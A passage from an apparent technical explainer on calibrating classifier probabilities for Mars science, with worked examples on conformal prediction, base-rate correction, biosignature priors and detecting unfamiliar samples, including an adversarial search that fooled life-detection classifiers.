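For the orbital images, the team chose matrix scaling because it had the highest accuracy and abstained less than the other methods. Out of every 1,000 validation images, the uncalibrated network would show 870 labels, about 50 of them wrong. With matrix scaling, it would show 760, about 17 of them wrong. Users would lose around 77 correct labels to avoid 33 incorrect ones, which seems a reasonable trade for a search site.

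The validation figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because the team fitted the scaling methods to the validation images. Matrix scaling still performed well on separate test images, with a calibration error of 0.022, 96.7 percent accuracy on predictions above the threshold and an abstention rate of 20 percent.

Those averages hide poor results for some rare classes. HiRISENet was right about only 18 percent of the test images it labelled "impact ejecta" (debris from a meteorite strike). The class makes up less than 1 percent of the labelled images, so it hardly affects the overall calibration error. The network also found almost none of the 42 "spiders" (pits with radiating troughs near the south pole). The spiders in the test set looked so different from those in the validation set that even human labellers had trouble recognising them as the same thing. A MOMA team would have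 the same reason to worry about phospholipids, which may have few examples but matter more than most other classes.

For the rover images, the team chose temperature scaling because it needs the least computation. Matrix scaling would probably have been a poor choice because it has 380 adjustable numbers for 19 classes, and the team had only 300 validation images. Even after temperature scaling, 9.7 percent of the labels above the display threshold were wrong. Those labels have stated probabilities from 0.9 up to 1, so a calibrated network should have a lower error rate.

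Wagstaff and colleagues drew several lessons from three years of public use. Classes are hard to define in advance because a mission keeps finding new things. One label per image is often not enough, since a crater can contain a dark streak and a photograph can show both the rover and the horizon. Excluding "other", craters made up nearly twice as large a share of the confident labels in the full archive as in the labelled set, perhaps because the labelled set did not represent all of Mars, or because the network was more confident about craters than about other features.

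Abstention can also mislead users who want to do more than search. The 0.9 threshold keeps the displayed labels accurate, but small, faint or degraded craters are less likely to reach it, so many of them would be missing if someone counted the displayed craters to estimate the age of a surface.

A later classifier for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers allows several labels per image. In *Content-Based Classification of Mars Exploration Rover Pancam Images*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues calibrated each of its 25 classes separately, using a temperature and a constant. At the 0.9 threshold, the share of "bright soil" labels that were correct rose from 68 to 92 percent, while the share of bright-soil images that the classifier found fell from 34 to 32 percent. For ten of the classes, the classifier found nothing above the threshold. One of these, "arm hardware", had a calibration error of 0.006. It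 appears in only 4 of 3,004 images, so a classifier that always gives it a probability near zero will be almost perfectly calibrated for that class.

The PDS Imaging Node, which runs the search site, released a rewritten version called Atlas IV in February 2026 and a major interface update in October. A software catalogue entry, NASA's *Planetary Data System Image Atlas IV*, lists "machine learning-driven feature classification" among the features. Neither the entry nor the node's announcements name the networks now in use or give a display threshold, so the 2021 accuracy figures may not apply to the labels users see today.

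### Conformal prediction

Scaling methods are meant to make a classifier's stated probabilities accurate. Conformal prediction instead uses those probabilities, even if they are inaccurate, to build a set of classes that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent.

In one simple version, the developers run the classifier on 99 labelled cases that it was not trained on and list the probabilities it gave to the correct class in each case, from highest to lowest. The 90th number becomes the cutoff. For a new case, the program returns every class whose stated probability is at least that high. If the cutoff were 0.07, the program would return "phospholipids or fatty acids" for the original phospholipid spectrum, which had probabilities of 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04.

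The guarantee comes from the ranking. If the new case is the same sort of case as the other 99, the probability assigned to its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the set includes the correct class. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or even good for the guarantee to hold, but a bad classifier will produce large sets, which aren't much help.

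For a team deciding whether to use up an oven, a set of possible labels can be more useful than an abstention. The set "phospholipids or fatty acids" doesn't settle which one is present, but both are organic molecules that the team might want to examine in the same way. If the set were "phospholipids or hematite", the team would have a reason to look at the spectrum again before using the oven.

Small calibration sets limit this method too. With fewer than nine labelled cases, it can guarantee a 90 percent hit rate only by returning every class. With 99, the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the laboratory might have drawn, and the hit rate for any one calibration set will typically be within about three percentage points of 90 percent.

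The hit rate is also an average over all kinds of samples. If 95 percent of samples are minerals and the sets for minerals are right 93 percent of the time, the overall rate would be 90 percent even if the sets for organic samples were right only 33 percent of the time. Developers can set a separate cutoff for each class, but then each class needs enough labelled cases of its own.

The most important condition is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in among the old ones should not change the probabilities of the observations. Spectra from the Engineering Test Unit at Goddard and spectra from a flight instrument on Mars are unlikely to be exchangeable, because the rocks, the mix of samples and the instrument will differ. Also, no prediction set, however large, can include a substance that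 is missing from the list of classes.

### When conditions change

Temperature scaling similarly depends on the assumption, made by Guo and colleagues, that the training, validation and test cases all come from the same distribution, which quickly stops being true for a moving rover.

Wagstaff and colleagues divided the Curiosity rover's photographs by date, using images from Martian days 949 to 1920 of the mission for validation and images from days 1921 to 2224 for testing. After temperature scaling, the labels above the threshold were wrong 3.5 percent of the time on the validation images and 9.7 percent of the time on the test images, which showed new terrain. The network still abstained at about the same rate (52.7 and 51.8 percent).

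Some of that decline could be chance, because only about 142 validation images and 289 test images passed the threshold. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large if the images were independent, but photographs taken at the same stop are often alike, which makes the evidence weaker.

More recent work on Mars images has concentrated on accuracy. *Mars-Bench* (Purohit, Gajera and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 labelled datasets, including ones from the NASA classifiers, and keeps different cameras and missions separate so that researchers can train on one and test on another. The collection would be a good basis for studying calibration under changed conditions, but the paper's main classification results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's images that a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. These scores are calculated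 from the classifier's final labels, not its stated probabilities.

*MOMO* (Purohit, Gajera and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network that learned general features from about 12 million orbital images before its developers trained it for specific tasks. It reached an F1 score of 0.91 on the orbital landmark images, against 0.92 for a network that started from everyday photographs. Learning the general features from a different Mars camera made almost no difference to the score. That is encouraging for developers with little data, but all of these networks were then trained on labelled landmark images from the camera that took the test images, so the result gives little evidence of how well they would work with an unfamiliar camera. The scores also don't show whether predictions given a probability of 0.9 are correct 90 percent of the time.

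Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that testing under matching conditions is insufficient for scientific work. Their examples are battery-life forecasts whose ranges are accurate on reserved data but ignore how batteries drift in use, and epidemic forecasts whose guarantees may hold for past data but fail after a government intervenes. This is a position paper and gives no measured error rates for these examples, but the Curiosity results fit the pattern. Trivedi and Nord recommend testing with shifted data and structured noise, and checking whether the results change when developers retrain the network.

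A MOMA team could do some of this before launch. It could reserve all the spectra from certain samples, all those recorded at certain laser energies, or all those from the most recent year, and draw a separate reliability diagram for each. None of these sets would reproduce the conditions on Mars. But if the calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.10 when the laser energy changed, the scientists would know not to rely on the percentages after a similar change in flight.

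### Saying what the number is about

Trivedi and Nord's larger complaint is that researchers often calculate an uncertainty for one thing and use it to support a claim about another. They call this "construct drift". For example, an astronomer can't work out where to point a telescope from a confidence interval for a property of the universe. They want researchers to state what they are estimating, what decision the estimate will serve, what kind of uncertainty figure they are using and what justifies it.

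A well-calibrated probability can serve many purposes, but it is easily misread. In the Image Atlas, the 0.9 threshold concerns one label on one image and is meant to spare people searching the archive from wrong results. Other users would need a different figure from the same network. A geologist counting craters needs to know how many the network missed, and a rover engineer looking for wheel damage may prefer to see every doubtful photograph.

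In Eric Lyness's MOMA example, the 87 percent applies to the label of a laser spectrum, but the science team will want to know whether the rock contains phospholipids and whether to use up an oven on it. The display could at least include a caption giving the number's scope: "Chance that this spectrum's label is correct, if the sample is one of the 67 in our library. Tested on laboratory samples only."

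## Correcting a probability for how rare the target is

If phospholipids are much rarer in Martian rock than in the training set, even a calibrated classifier will give them probabilities that are too high. The team can correct these with simple arithmetic if it knows how rare phospholipids are in the rock.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.87 corresponds to odds of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 6.7 convert back to 6.7/7.7, or about 0.87.

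Let $T$ mean that a sample contains the target, $N$ that it does not, and $x$ the observed spectrum. By Bayes' rule, $P(T|x)$ is $P(x|T)\,P(T)/P(x)$, and $P(N|x)$ is $P(x|N)\,P(N)/P(x)$. Dividing the first by the second removes $P(x)$:

$$\frac{P(T|x)}{P(N|x)} = \frac{P(x|T)}{P(x|N)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(N)}$$

The last fraction is the base rate, written as odds. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the spectrum is if the target is present than if it is absent.

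The same equation holds in the laboratory and on Mars. If the likelihood ratio is the same in both places, only the base rate differs, so

$$\text{new odds} = \text{stated odds} \times \frac{\text{actual base-rate odds}}{\text{training base-rate odds}}$$

Suppose a calibrated classifier, trained on equal numbers of samples with and without phospholipids, gives a sample a 0.87 probability of containing them. That probability corresponds to odds of 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. If 2 percent of the mission's samples contain phospholipids, the actual odds of finding them in a sample are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Because the training odds were 1, the corrected odds are 6.7 × 0.0204, or 0.137, which is a probability of 0.12.

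Counting samples gives the same answer. Suppose a pattern of peaks appears in the spectra of 40 of 100 samples with phospholipids and 6 of 100 without. If 20 of 1,000 samples on the mission contain phospholipids, 8 of those 20 show the pattern, and so do about 59 of the other 980. Only 8 of these 67 samples, or 12 percent, contain phospholipids.

The table applies the correction to three stated probabilities, all from classifiers trained on equal halves:

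| Actual base rate | Stated 0.87 | Stated 0.99 | Stated 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 10 percent | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 2 percent | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1 percent | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

For rare targets, the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 matters a great deal, but calibration tests are weakest at such high probabilities. A laboratory would need about 300 independent cases without a single error just to show that the error rate is probably below 1 percent. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which derives the same correction, points out that correcting for the base rate doesn't change the size of an error in the logarithm of the odds. If a classifier gives 0.999 when 0.99 would be right, its odds are about ten times too high both before and after the correction.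 At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the corrected probability would be 0.50 instead of 0.09.

### Several classes at once

With more than two classes, the team multiplies each stated probability $p_i$ by the ratio $r_i$ of that class's actual base rate to its training base rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,r_i}{\sum_j p_j\,r_j}$$

The invented network gave phospholipids 0.87, fatty acids 0.09 and hematite 0.04. If it had trained on equal numbers of each, but the mission's samples were 1 percent phospholipids, 4 percent fatty acids and 95 percent hematite, the corrected probabilities would be 0.17, 0.07 and 0.76, and hematite would rank first. The correction is equivalent to adding a constant, $\ln r_i$, to each class's score before softmax.

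The correction works only if all the probabilities are right, including the small ones. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes classifiers that are calibrated for every class from those that are calibrated only for their top choice. The usual expected calibration error tests only the top choice. In the example, the correction raised hematite's probability from 0.04 to 0.76, so an error in the 0.04 would have mattered more than an error in the 0.09 for fatty acids.

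### When the correction applies

The correction assumes that the classes have become more or less common but still look the same. Statisticians call this label shift or prior shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, where each disease causes the same symptoms as before, but a patient with symptoms of the spreading disease is now more likely to have it.

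Phospholipids embedded in Martian minerals could produce different peaks from phospholipids in a laboratory mixture. Knowing the base rate would not help much if they did. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that classifiers are generally hard to adapt when the relationship between measurements and classes has changed in an unknown way.

A class made up of "everything else" is especially likely to break the assumption, because its contents can change. Suppose the 100 samples without phospholipids in the counting example were all fatty acids, but on the mission only 100 of the 980 such samples are fatty acids and the rest are minerals that never produce the pattern. Then 6 of the 980 show the pattern instead of 59, and the probability of phospholipids is 8/14, or 0.57, compared with 0.12 from the simple correction. Listing fatty acids and minerals as separate classes would avoid this error.

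### Reporting a likelihood ratio

A team can also publish only the likelihood ratio, without a base rate. For a single spectrum, this ratio is the odds implied by the classifier's probability divided by the odds of the target in the training set, which gives 6.7 in the first example.

If a classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, the team can calculate likelihood ratios from its hit rate (the share of target samples it identifies) and its false positive rate (the share of other samples it wrongly assigns to the target). A classifier that identifies 90 percent of phospholipid samples and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, for a positive answer. For a negative answer, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. At a base rate of 2 percent, a positive answer raises the probability to 0.27, and a negative one lowers it to 0.002. The ratio of 18 is an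 average over all positive answers, so it understates the evidence from a very clear spectrum and overstates the evidence from one that barely passed the threshold.

The likelihood ratio is useful because scientists who disagree about how common phospholipids are can each apply their own base rate, and later readers can apply a better one. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, recommend paying particular attention to this kind of ratio, which they call the Bayes factor, because, unlike the prior odds, it depends on the data. Pohorille, at NASA's Ames Research Center, has proposed comparing possible signs of life for planned missions using Bayesian testing together with signal detection theory, which is based on hit rates and false alarms.

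Readers may mistake a likelihood ratio of 18 for odds of 18 to 1 that phospholipids are present, so a table of results for several base rates should accompany the ratio. The ratio is also only as reliable as the estimate of the false positive rate. If a laboratory tests 100 samples without phospholipids and gets no false positives, the true false positive rate could still easily be as high as 3 percent, which would make the ratio 30 rather than infinite.

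### When nobody knows the base rate

A team with many measurements can sometimes estimate the base rate from the classifier's outputs, as *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (2023) explains. The classifier with a 5 percent false positive rate would flag 5 percent of samples even if none contained the target. If it flagged 8 percent of 10,000 samples, the base rate would be (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5 percent. With only 25 samples, it would flag one or two on average whether the base rate was zero or 3.5 percent, so the method suits large image archives better than a rover that drills only a few samples.

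Astronomers can't estimate how common life is on other planets by counting cases, because Earth is the only known one. They have still proposed using Bayes' rule to assess biosignatures (possible signs of life), mainly in the atmospheres of exoplanets, which are planets around other stars. Catling, Krissansen-Totton and colleagues (2017), in *Exoplanet Biosignatures*, suggest simulating planets with and without life to estimate how probable the observed data would be in each case, then combining these two likelihoods with a prior. The prior is the probability of life before anyone looks at the data, given what is known about the planet and its star.

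Catling and colleagues give the example of an Earth-sized planet with an oxygen-rich atmosphere and evidence of an ocean. They suppose that the data have a probability of 0.80 if the planet has life and 0.25 if it doesn't, and they set the prior probability of life at 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 3.2, and the probability of life given the data is 0.76. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, it would be 0.003. They warn that if life is very rare, scientists are likely to read too much into such data.

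They start at 0.5 because the Sun's habitable zone currently contains two rocky planets, Earth and Mars, and one of them is known to have life. They concede that this choice is easy to criticise, but argue that the exact prior stops mattering as the probability of the data without life approaches zero. However, the smaller the prior, the closer to zero that probability has to be. To reach a 90 percent probability of life in their example, the probability of the data without life must be below about 0.09 for a prior of 0.5, and below about 1 in 11 million for a prior of one in a million.

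Even the fact that Earth has life may not help to set the prior. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter that people could only find themselves on a planet where life began. They would observe life on their own planet whether it starts easily or hardly ever, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation leaves the prior unchanged.

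*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects this with an analogy. You couldn't wonder whether your parents used contraception if they had never conceived you, but your existence is still evidence that they didn't use it. If the yearly chance of conception is 0.85 without contraception and 0.01 with it, and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they didn't use it is 0.99. The analogy works for one particular couple, but it is less clear that it works for planets. If there are enough planets, life will probably start somewhere even if it hardly ever does, and observers will find themselves there. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a systematic way to handle such selection effects, but still describes the abundance of life as deeply uncertain.

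Some researchers therefore don't commit to a single prior. *A Complex Systems Approach to Exoplanet Atmospheric Chemistry* (2023) calculates the probability of life across the whole range of priors and finds that it is often high only when the prior is high. *Toward Inferring the Surface Fluxes of Biosignature Gases on Rocky Exoplanets* (2026) uses a spectrum to estimate how much gas a planet's surface must be releasing, and calls the prior for life the "final unknown" in converting that estimate into a probability of life.

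### Explanations nobody has thought of

Foote, Sinhadc and colleagues (2022) conclude in *False positives and the challenge of testing the alien hypothesis* that a confident claim of life needs either a strong prior for life or a signature with no false positives. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Confidence of Life Detection* that scientists can rarely say how probable a false positive is. The probability of seeing the data if there is no life has to include every non-living cause, even those nobody has thought of yet.

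They support this with two past examples. In 1957, the astronomer William Sinton took features in the spectrum of Mars as evidence that plant life there was "extremely likely", but they turned out to come from deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in Earth's atmosphere. In 2016, a team ruled out a non-living origin for layered structures in 3.7-billion-year-old rock from Greenland. Two years later, another team attributed them to deformation and chemical alteration of the rock, although the original team still defends its view.

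Vickers and colleagues believe that research into non-living mimics has barely begun, so they see no responsible way to assign them a probability. Choosing 0.5 would express only one person's opinion, and an honest range might run from 0 to 1. They accept that if scientists had eliminated every alternative, the probability of life would be 1 whatever the prior. Otherwise, they recommend the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's verbal confidence ratings, which depend on the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree.

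The objection is convincing against a precise figure such as 76 percent. But the proposed alternative has the same problem, because an expert who has "medium confidence" that a signal comes from life must also have some view of how likely an unknown mimic is. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question exactly how their scheme should account for unknown mimics.

Kipping and Wright include unknown natural processes in the calculation. Suppose scientists are certain that no known natural process explains a signal, and let $u$ be the probability that an unknown one does. The odds in favour of alien life are then at most $(1-u)/u$. To claim odds of 10 to 1, a team must believe that $u$ is no higher than 1/11, or about 9 percent. The formula doesn't give the value of $u$, so the team has to defend that belief to critics.

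Treating the rate of mimics as completely unknown greatly increases the number of planets needed for strong evidence of life. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, imagines a telescope that never makes a detection error, and assumes that any rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible both for life and for mimics. Even if every planet observed showed the signal, it would take 12,366 planets to reach a Bayes factor of 10, because a mimic that occurs on every planet would explain the results just as well. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned space telescope, might survey about 25. If all 25 showed the signal, the Bayes factor would be only 3.9.

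Setting an upper limit on the mimic rate reduces the number of planets dramatically, but the result depends on the limit:

| Highest mimic rate considered possible | Planets needed, if all show the signal |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 83 |
| 0.999 | 461 |
| 0.9999 | 2,165 |
| 1 | 12,366 |

It is hard to see how anyone could justify 0.999 over 0.9999, as Kipping says, so these results largely support Vickers and colleagues.

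Kipping's workaround is to compare two groups of planets that have the same rate of mimics but different rates of life. If the signal is much more common in one group, mimics alone can't explain the difference. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible pairs of counts (24 percent) would be strong evidence for life. Because some pairs are more likely than others, this percentage is not the chance of success. Suitable groups are hard to find because most differences that affect life, such as a planet's distance from its star, also affect its chemistry and therefore the rate of mimics.

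*Comparative biosignatures with systemic retrievals* (2025) similarly proposes measuring an "abiotic baseline" instead of assuming one, and looking for planets that depart from it. A measured baseline would account for unknown processes that are common on lifeless planets, but probably not for one that happens only where conditions also suit life.

Others question whether the case for life has to rest on a calculation like this. *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026) argues that astrobiology can be rigorous if it judges explanations by their coherence and how much they explain. That may be a good way to choose between theories, but Sinton's plant explanation was coherent too, and it was wrong. Gillen, in *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, argues more practically that unknown probabilities limit Bayesian methods, but that people can still make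 decisions without them.

### What can still be calculated

Scientists can still compare life with a specific alternative. If a model predicts that volcanoes would produce the observed gases on 1 percent of lifeless planets, and life would produce them on 80 percent of inhabited ones, the data favour life over volcanoes by 80 to 1. This ratio compares life only with volcanoes, so it stays valid if someone later thinks of another lifeless source of the gases.

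Unknown mimics, lifeless processes that produce the same signal as life, also limit the claim. If a lifeless planet has at least a 1 percent chance of producing the signal in some unknown way, the likelihood ratio for life cannot exceed 100. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the probability of life would then be at most about 9 percent. A better instrument or classifier would not change that limit, but laboratory work on mimics might.

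Finally, a team can calculate the prior that a conclusion requires. With the likelihood ratio of 3.2 in the oxygen example, a reader would have to start with a probability of at least 0.74 to reach 0.90. With a ratio of 100, a starting probability of 0.08 would be enough. Publishing these figures would show readers how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much from the prior.

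## Recognising samples unlike the training data

The corrections described so far assume that a sample belongs to one of the listed classes. That assumption fails for an out-of-distribution sample, which is of a kind not in the training data, and improving the calibration or the base rate won't help. Such samples may well turn up on Mars, so a team needs a separate way to detect them.

### How an unfamiliar sample gets a high probability

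A trained classifier assigns every measurement to one of its listed classes, even a measurement that resembles nothing in the training set. In *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, Lee and Wagstaff (2019) ran photographs from the Curiosity rover through a network trained on 1,000 classes of everyday pictures. The network's most common labels for the Martian ground were "sand viper" and "nematode", and it labelled the rover's wheels, which have a metal grille texture, as "waffle iron".

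A classifier can assign a high probability to a sample unlike anything in its training data. For example, a hypothetical classifier might separate phospholipids from fatty acids by a single measurement $r$, the height of one peak relative to a reference peak. After training, its phospholipid score exceeds its fatty acid score by $4(r - 0.5)$. If the phospholipids in the training set had ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, their stated probabilities range from 0.77 to 0.94. An unknown mineral with a ratio of 3 is nothing like them, but its score gap is 10, which gives it a phospholipid probability of 0.99995. The probability is so high because the mineral falls on the phospholipid side of the boundary, farther from it than any phospholipid in the training set. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.7 would lower the probability only to 0.997.

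A decision tree has a milder version of the problem. If a tree splits on whether the ratio is above 0.5, ratios of 1 and 3 follow the same branch, so the stated probability stops rising but doesn't fall as samples become stranger.

### The Avida experiment

Nobody has samples of alien life to test a classifier on. In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) used digital organisms instead. They worked with Avida, a system Adami devised in 1993 in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Each program was a string of nine instructions from a set of 26, which allows 26⁹, or about 5.43 trillion, different strings. An earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of them can replicate, roughly one in 150 million, so the researchers could check every answer the classifier gave.

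A neural network was trained on 80 percent of the replicators and an equal number of randomly chosen non-replicators. On a test set of 3,618 of each, it identified every replicator and misclassified two non-replicators, for an accuracy of 99.97 percent.

Gupta and Adami then searched for strings that the network would wrongly classify as replicators. They started from a random string, or from one letter repeated nine times, and changed one letter at a time. After each change they queried the network for the probability that the new string was a replicator, and kept the change only if the probability had risen. From random starts, the average probability rose from zero to 0.83 after 50 queries and 0.997 after 100. After 150 it reached 1.0000 to four decimal places, as did the average for strings that started as a repeated letter. None of the 1,560 runs ended at a real replicator.

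The search made 150 queries and rejected most of the changes to the code that it tried. Adami told Cooper (2026), in an interview for *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*, that there were about 15 changes. Popular Science's *AI labels a lot of stuff as alien life* incorrectly describes 150 small changes.

Most of the final strings differed from the nearest real replicator in three or four of their nine letters. Several appeared repeatedly from different starting points. Gupta and Adami conclude that the network had learned the general pattern of a replicator but not the exact combinations that make one work.

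The result wasn't peculiar to one network. The researchers repeated the search on six other kinds of classifier, all with a test accuracy of at least 99.9 percent. The table shows the highest probability found within 300 queries, averaged over all runs, and how often the best string was a real replicator:

| Classifier | Probability, repeated-letter starts | Probability, random starts | Real replicators (repeated / random) |
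|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Boosted trees | 97% | 97% | 3% / 4% |
| Convolutional network | 77% | 100% | 1% / 1% |
| Random forest | 41% | 75% | 13% / 26% |

The random forest did best, and its lead was larger than the probabilities alone show, because some of its high probabilities were correct. Even if all the real replicators it led to had a probability of 100 percent, the remaining runs would average about 32 percent from repeated letters and 66 percent from random starts, which is still high for strings that don't replicate.

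### How many false positives the whole space holds

Half of the test set was replicators, so two errors looked negligible. Replicators are extremely rare in the full set of strings, so the correction for rarity applies again and the errors matter much more. Two false positives among 3,618 random non-replicators is a rate of about 5.5 in 10,000. Applied to 5.43 trillion strings, that rate implies about 3 billion false positives, or around 83,000 for every real replicator.

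A count of two is a weak basis for such a large estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.7 to 20 in 10,000, which gives between 360 million and 11 billion false positives. But even the lower figure is about 10,000 times the number of replicators.

Another of the experiments supports the estimate. As a control, Gupta and Adami let the search accept every change, whether or not the probability rose. The highest probability along these random walks averaged only 19 percent from random starts and 29 percent from repeated letters. If we assume that the network gave nearly every string a probability close to either 0 or 1, the 19 percent means that about one walk in five came across a false positive within 300 queries. That works out at roughly 7 in 10,000 strings, close to the rate in the test set. (Neighbouring strings on a walk share eight letters,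 so this is only a rough check.)

### Does this apply to a space mission?

Gupta and Adami write in their abstract that using AI to detect life is "likely to yield significant false positives". They are more careful in their discussion, where they note that real classifiers analyse chemical signatures rather than sequences, and that the study "can only suggest a vulnerability". They didn't test any real spectra, though Adami told Cooper that real-world data would be the next step.

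The biggest gap in the argument is that it relies on a search that changes a sample one molecule at a time to raise the classifier's output, which Martian geology doesn't do. Without that search, the average maximum output was 19 to 29 percent, rather than 100 percent, and the classifier had a better than 99.9 percent chance of labelling a random non-replicator correctly.

However, natural samples also differ from random strings. Some non-living reactions make fatty acids, for example, so lifeless chemistry may produce near misses much more often than chance would. A science team also does some searching, because one MOMA laser run gives several hundred spectra and scientists will look hardest at the one with the highest probability of something interesting. With a false positive rate of 5.5 in 10,000, there is about a 15 percent chance of at least one false positive among 300 independent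 spectra.

The term "out-of-distribution" may also not fully describe the strings that misled the network, because the non-replicators in the training set came from the same pool of random strings. On average, a random draw would put at most about 260 near misses (strings within three letters of a replicator) among the 28,936 non-replicators used for training, so the network had few examples of the strings it most needed to reject. Adding more near misses to the training set might have helped, but none of the experiments did this.

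Gupta and Adami expect the problem to be worse with real data, because more measurements leave more room for false positives far from any training example. They cite a life-detection classifier that uses 8,149 features of each sample. It is a random forest, the type that best resisted their search. A model trained on living tissue has also failed on coal, a material unlike its training data, without any such search.

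### Allowing the answer "unknown"

Caleb Scharf, an astrobiologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Cooper that the study points to a critical challenge. He said algorithms can avoid the trap if they have an unknown category as well as "life" and "not life". He wants them to "notice situations where things look askew", and said his team was exploring methods for this.

Scharf leads a NASA project with Michael Wong of Carnegie Science. Carnegie Science's *Teaching A.I. to Detect Life* describes it as a five-year, $5 million effort to analyse at least 1,000 samples, from meteorites to fossils to living organisms. The team will train its models after collecting the data. Purdue University Northwest (2025) announced its part in the project in October, and the project does not seem to have produced a test of an unknown category yet.

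An unknown category would probably have prevented most of the false positives in Avida, but it would not settle the main scientific question, because a sample labelled "unknown" could contain alien life or an unfamiliar mineral, or the instrument could be dirty. The label is useful because it stops a team from relying on the percentages for the known categories, which do not apply to such a sample.

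There are several ways to decide when a sample is unknown.

The simplest method is to measure how far a sample is from the nearest training example. More than 94 percent of Avida's replicators belong to one network in which neighbours differ by a single letter, so most replicators in the test set were probably one letter away from a replicator in the training set. Most of the false positives were three or four letters away. Labelling every sample at least three letters away as "unknown" would have caught most of them. It would also have flagged a real replicator from an unfamiliar family, which is reasonable because someone should examine such a sample.

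MOMA's software already displays the spectrum in its database that is most similar to a new one. If it also displayed how far apart the two were, compared with typical pairs of spectra from the same sample, scientists would have a basic novelty check.

Distances work better if they account for how measurements vary together. The Mahalanobis distance does this:

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

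Here $x$ is the new measurement, $\mu$ is the average of the training measurements, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and which values rise and fall together. Suppose the heights of two peaks, after rescaling, each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A spectrum with both peaks at 1 has a $d^2$ of about 1. If one peak is at 1 and the other at −1, $d^2$ is 20, because the two heights rarely occur together even though each is common on its own.

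**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses a measurement into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. After training on typical examples, it should rebuild typical measurements well and unusual ones badly. Scharf's *The model is the message* (2025) describes the output as a statistically most probable reconstruction, so a large deviation from the input suggests an anomaly.

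Stefanuk and Skonieczny (2022), in *Novelty detection in rover-based planetary surface images using autoencoders*, found that networks that lose too little information when compressing images can rebuild unfamiliar ones too, and so fail to detect what is new in them. Their variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a range of possible codes rather than a single one, produced blurrier pictures but detected novelty at least as well.

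OpenMax adds an unknown class to a classifier without needing examples of it. For each known class, it averages the network's scores over that class's training examples and fits a curve to the distances of the examples farthest from the average. If a new sample's distance is far out on the curve, OpenMax moves part of the class's score to "unknown" before the softmax step.

The invented spectrum has scores of 4.0 for phospholipids, 1.7 for fatty acids and 1.0 for hematite. If the curve sets the share to move at 90 percent, the phospholipid score falls to 0.4 and the other 3.6 goes to "unknown". After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.79, and the probability of phospholipids is 0.03 instead of 0.87.

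Developers can train several networks from different random starting points and check whether their answers disagree. If five networks give phospholipids probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.12, the spread is a better reason for caution than the average of 0.65. Agreement is a weaker reason for confidence, because the networks, like the trees in a random forest, all learn from the same spectra.

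*Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) compared several of these approaches on an electronic nose, a chemical sensor used here to identify plant diseases from the gases they give off. The researchers left each class out of training in turn and checked whether the classifiers recognised it as new. They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel sample gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

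OpenMax scored 0.928, well above ordinary softmax probabilities. A random forest, a support vector machine and a distance measured inside the network all scored higher still. Averaging the support vector machine with the network did only about as well as the best single methods. On the familiar classes, all the methods were very accurate, with almost no difference between them.

A MOMA team could run the same kind of test by leaving whole samples or categories out of the training data. It could set the novelty threshold so that, say, 5 percent of familiar laboratory samples go to a scientist for review. It is harder to know what share of unfamiliar Martian samples the threshold would catch, because the omitted laboratory samples may differ much less from the training data than Martian samples do.

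### Tests on Curiosity's images

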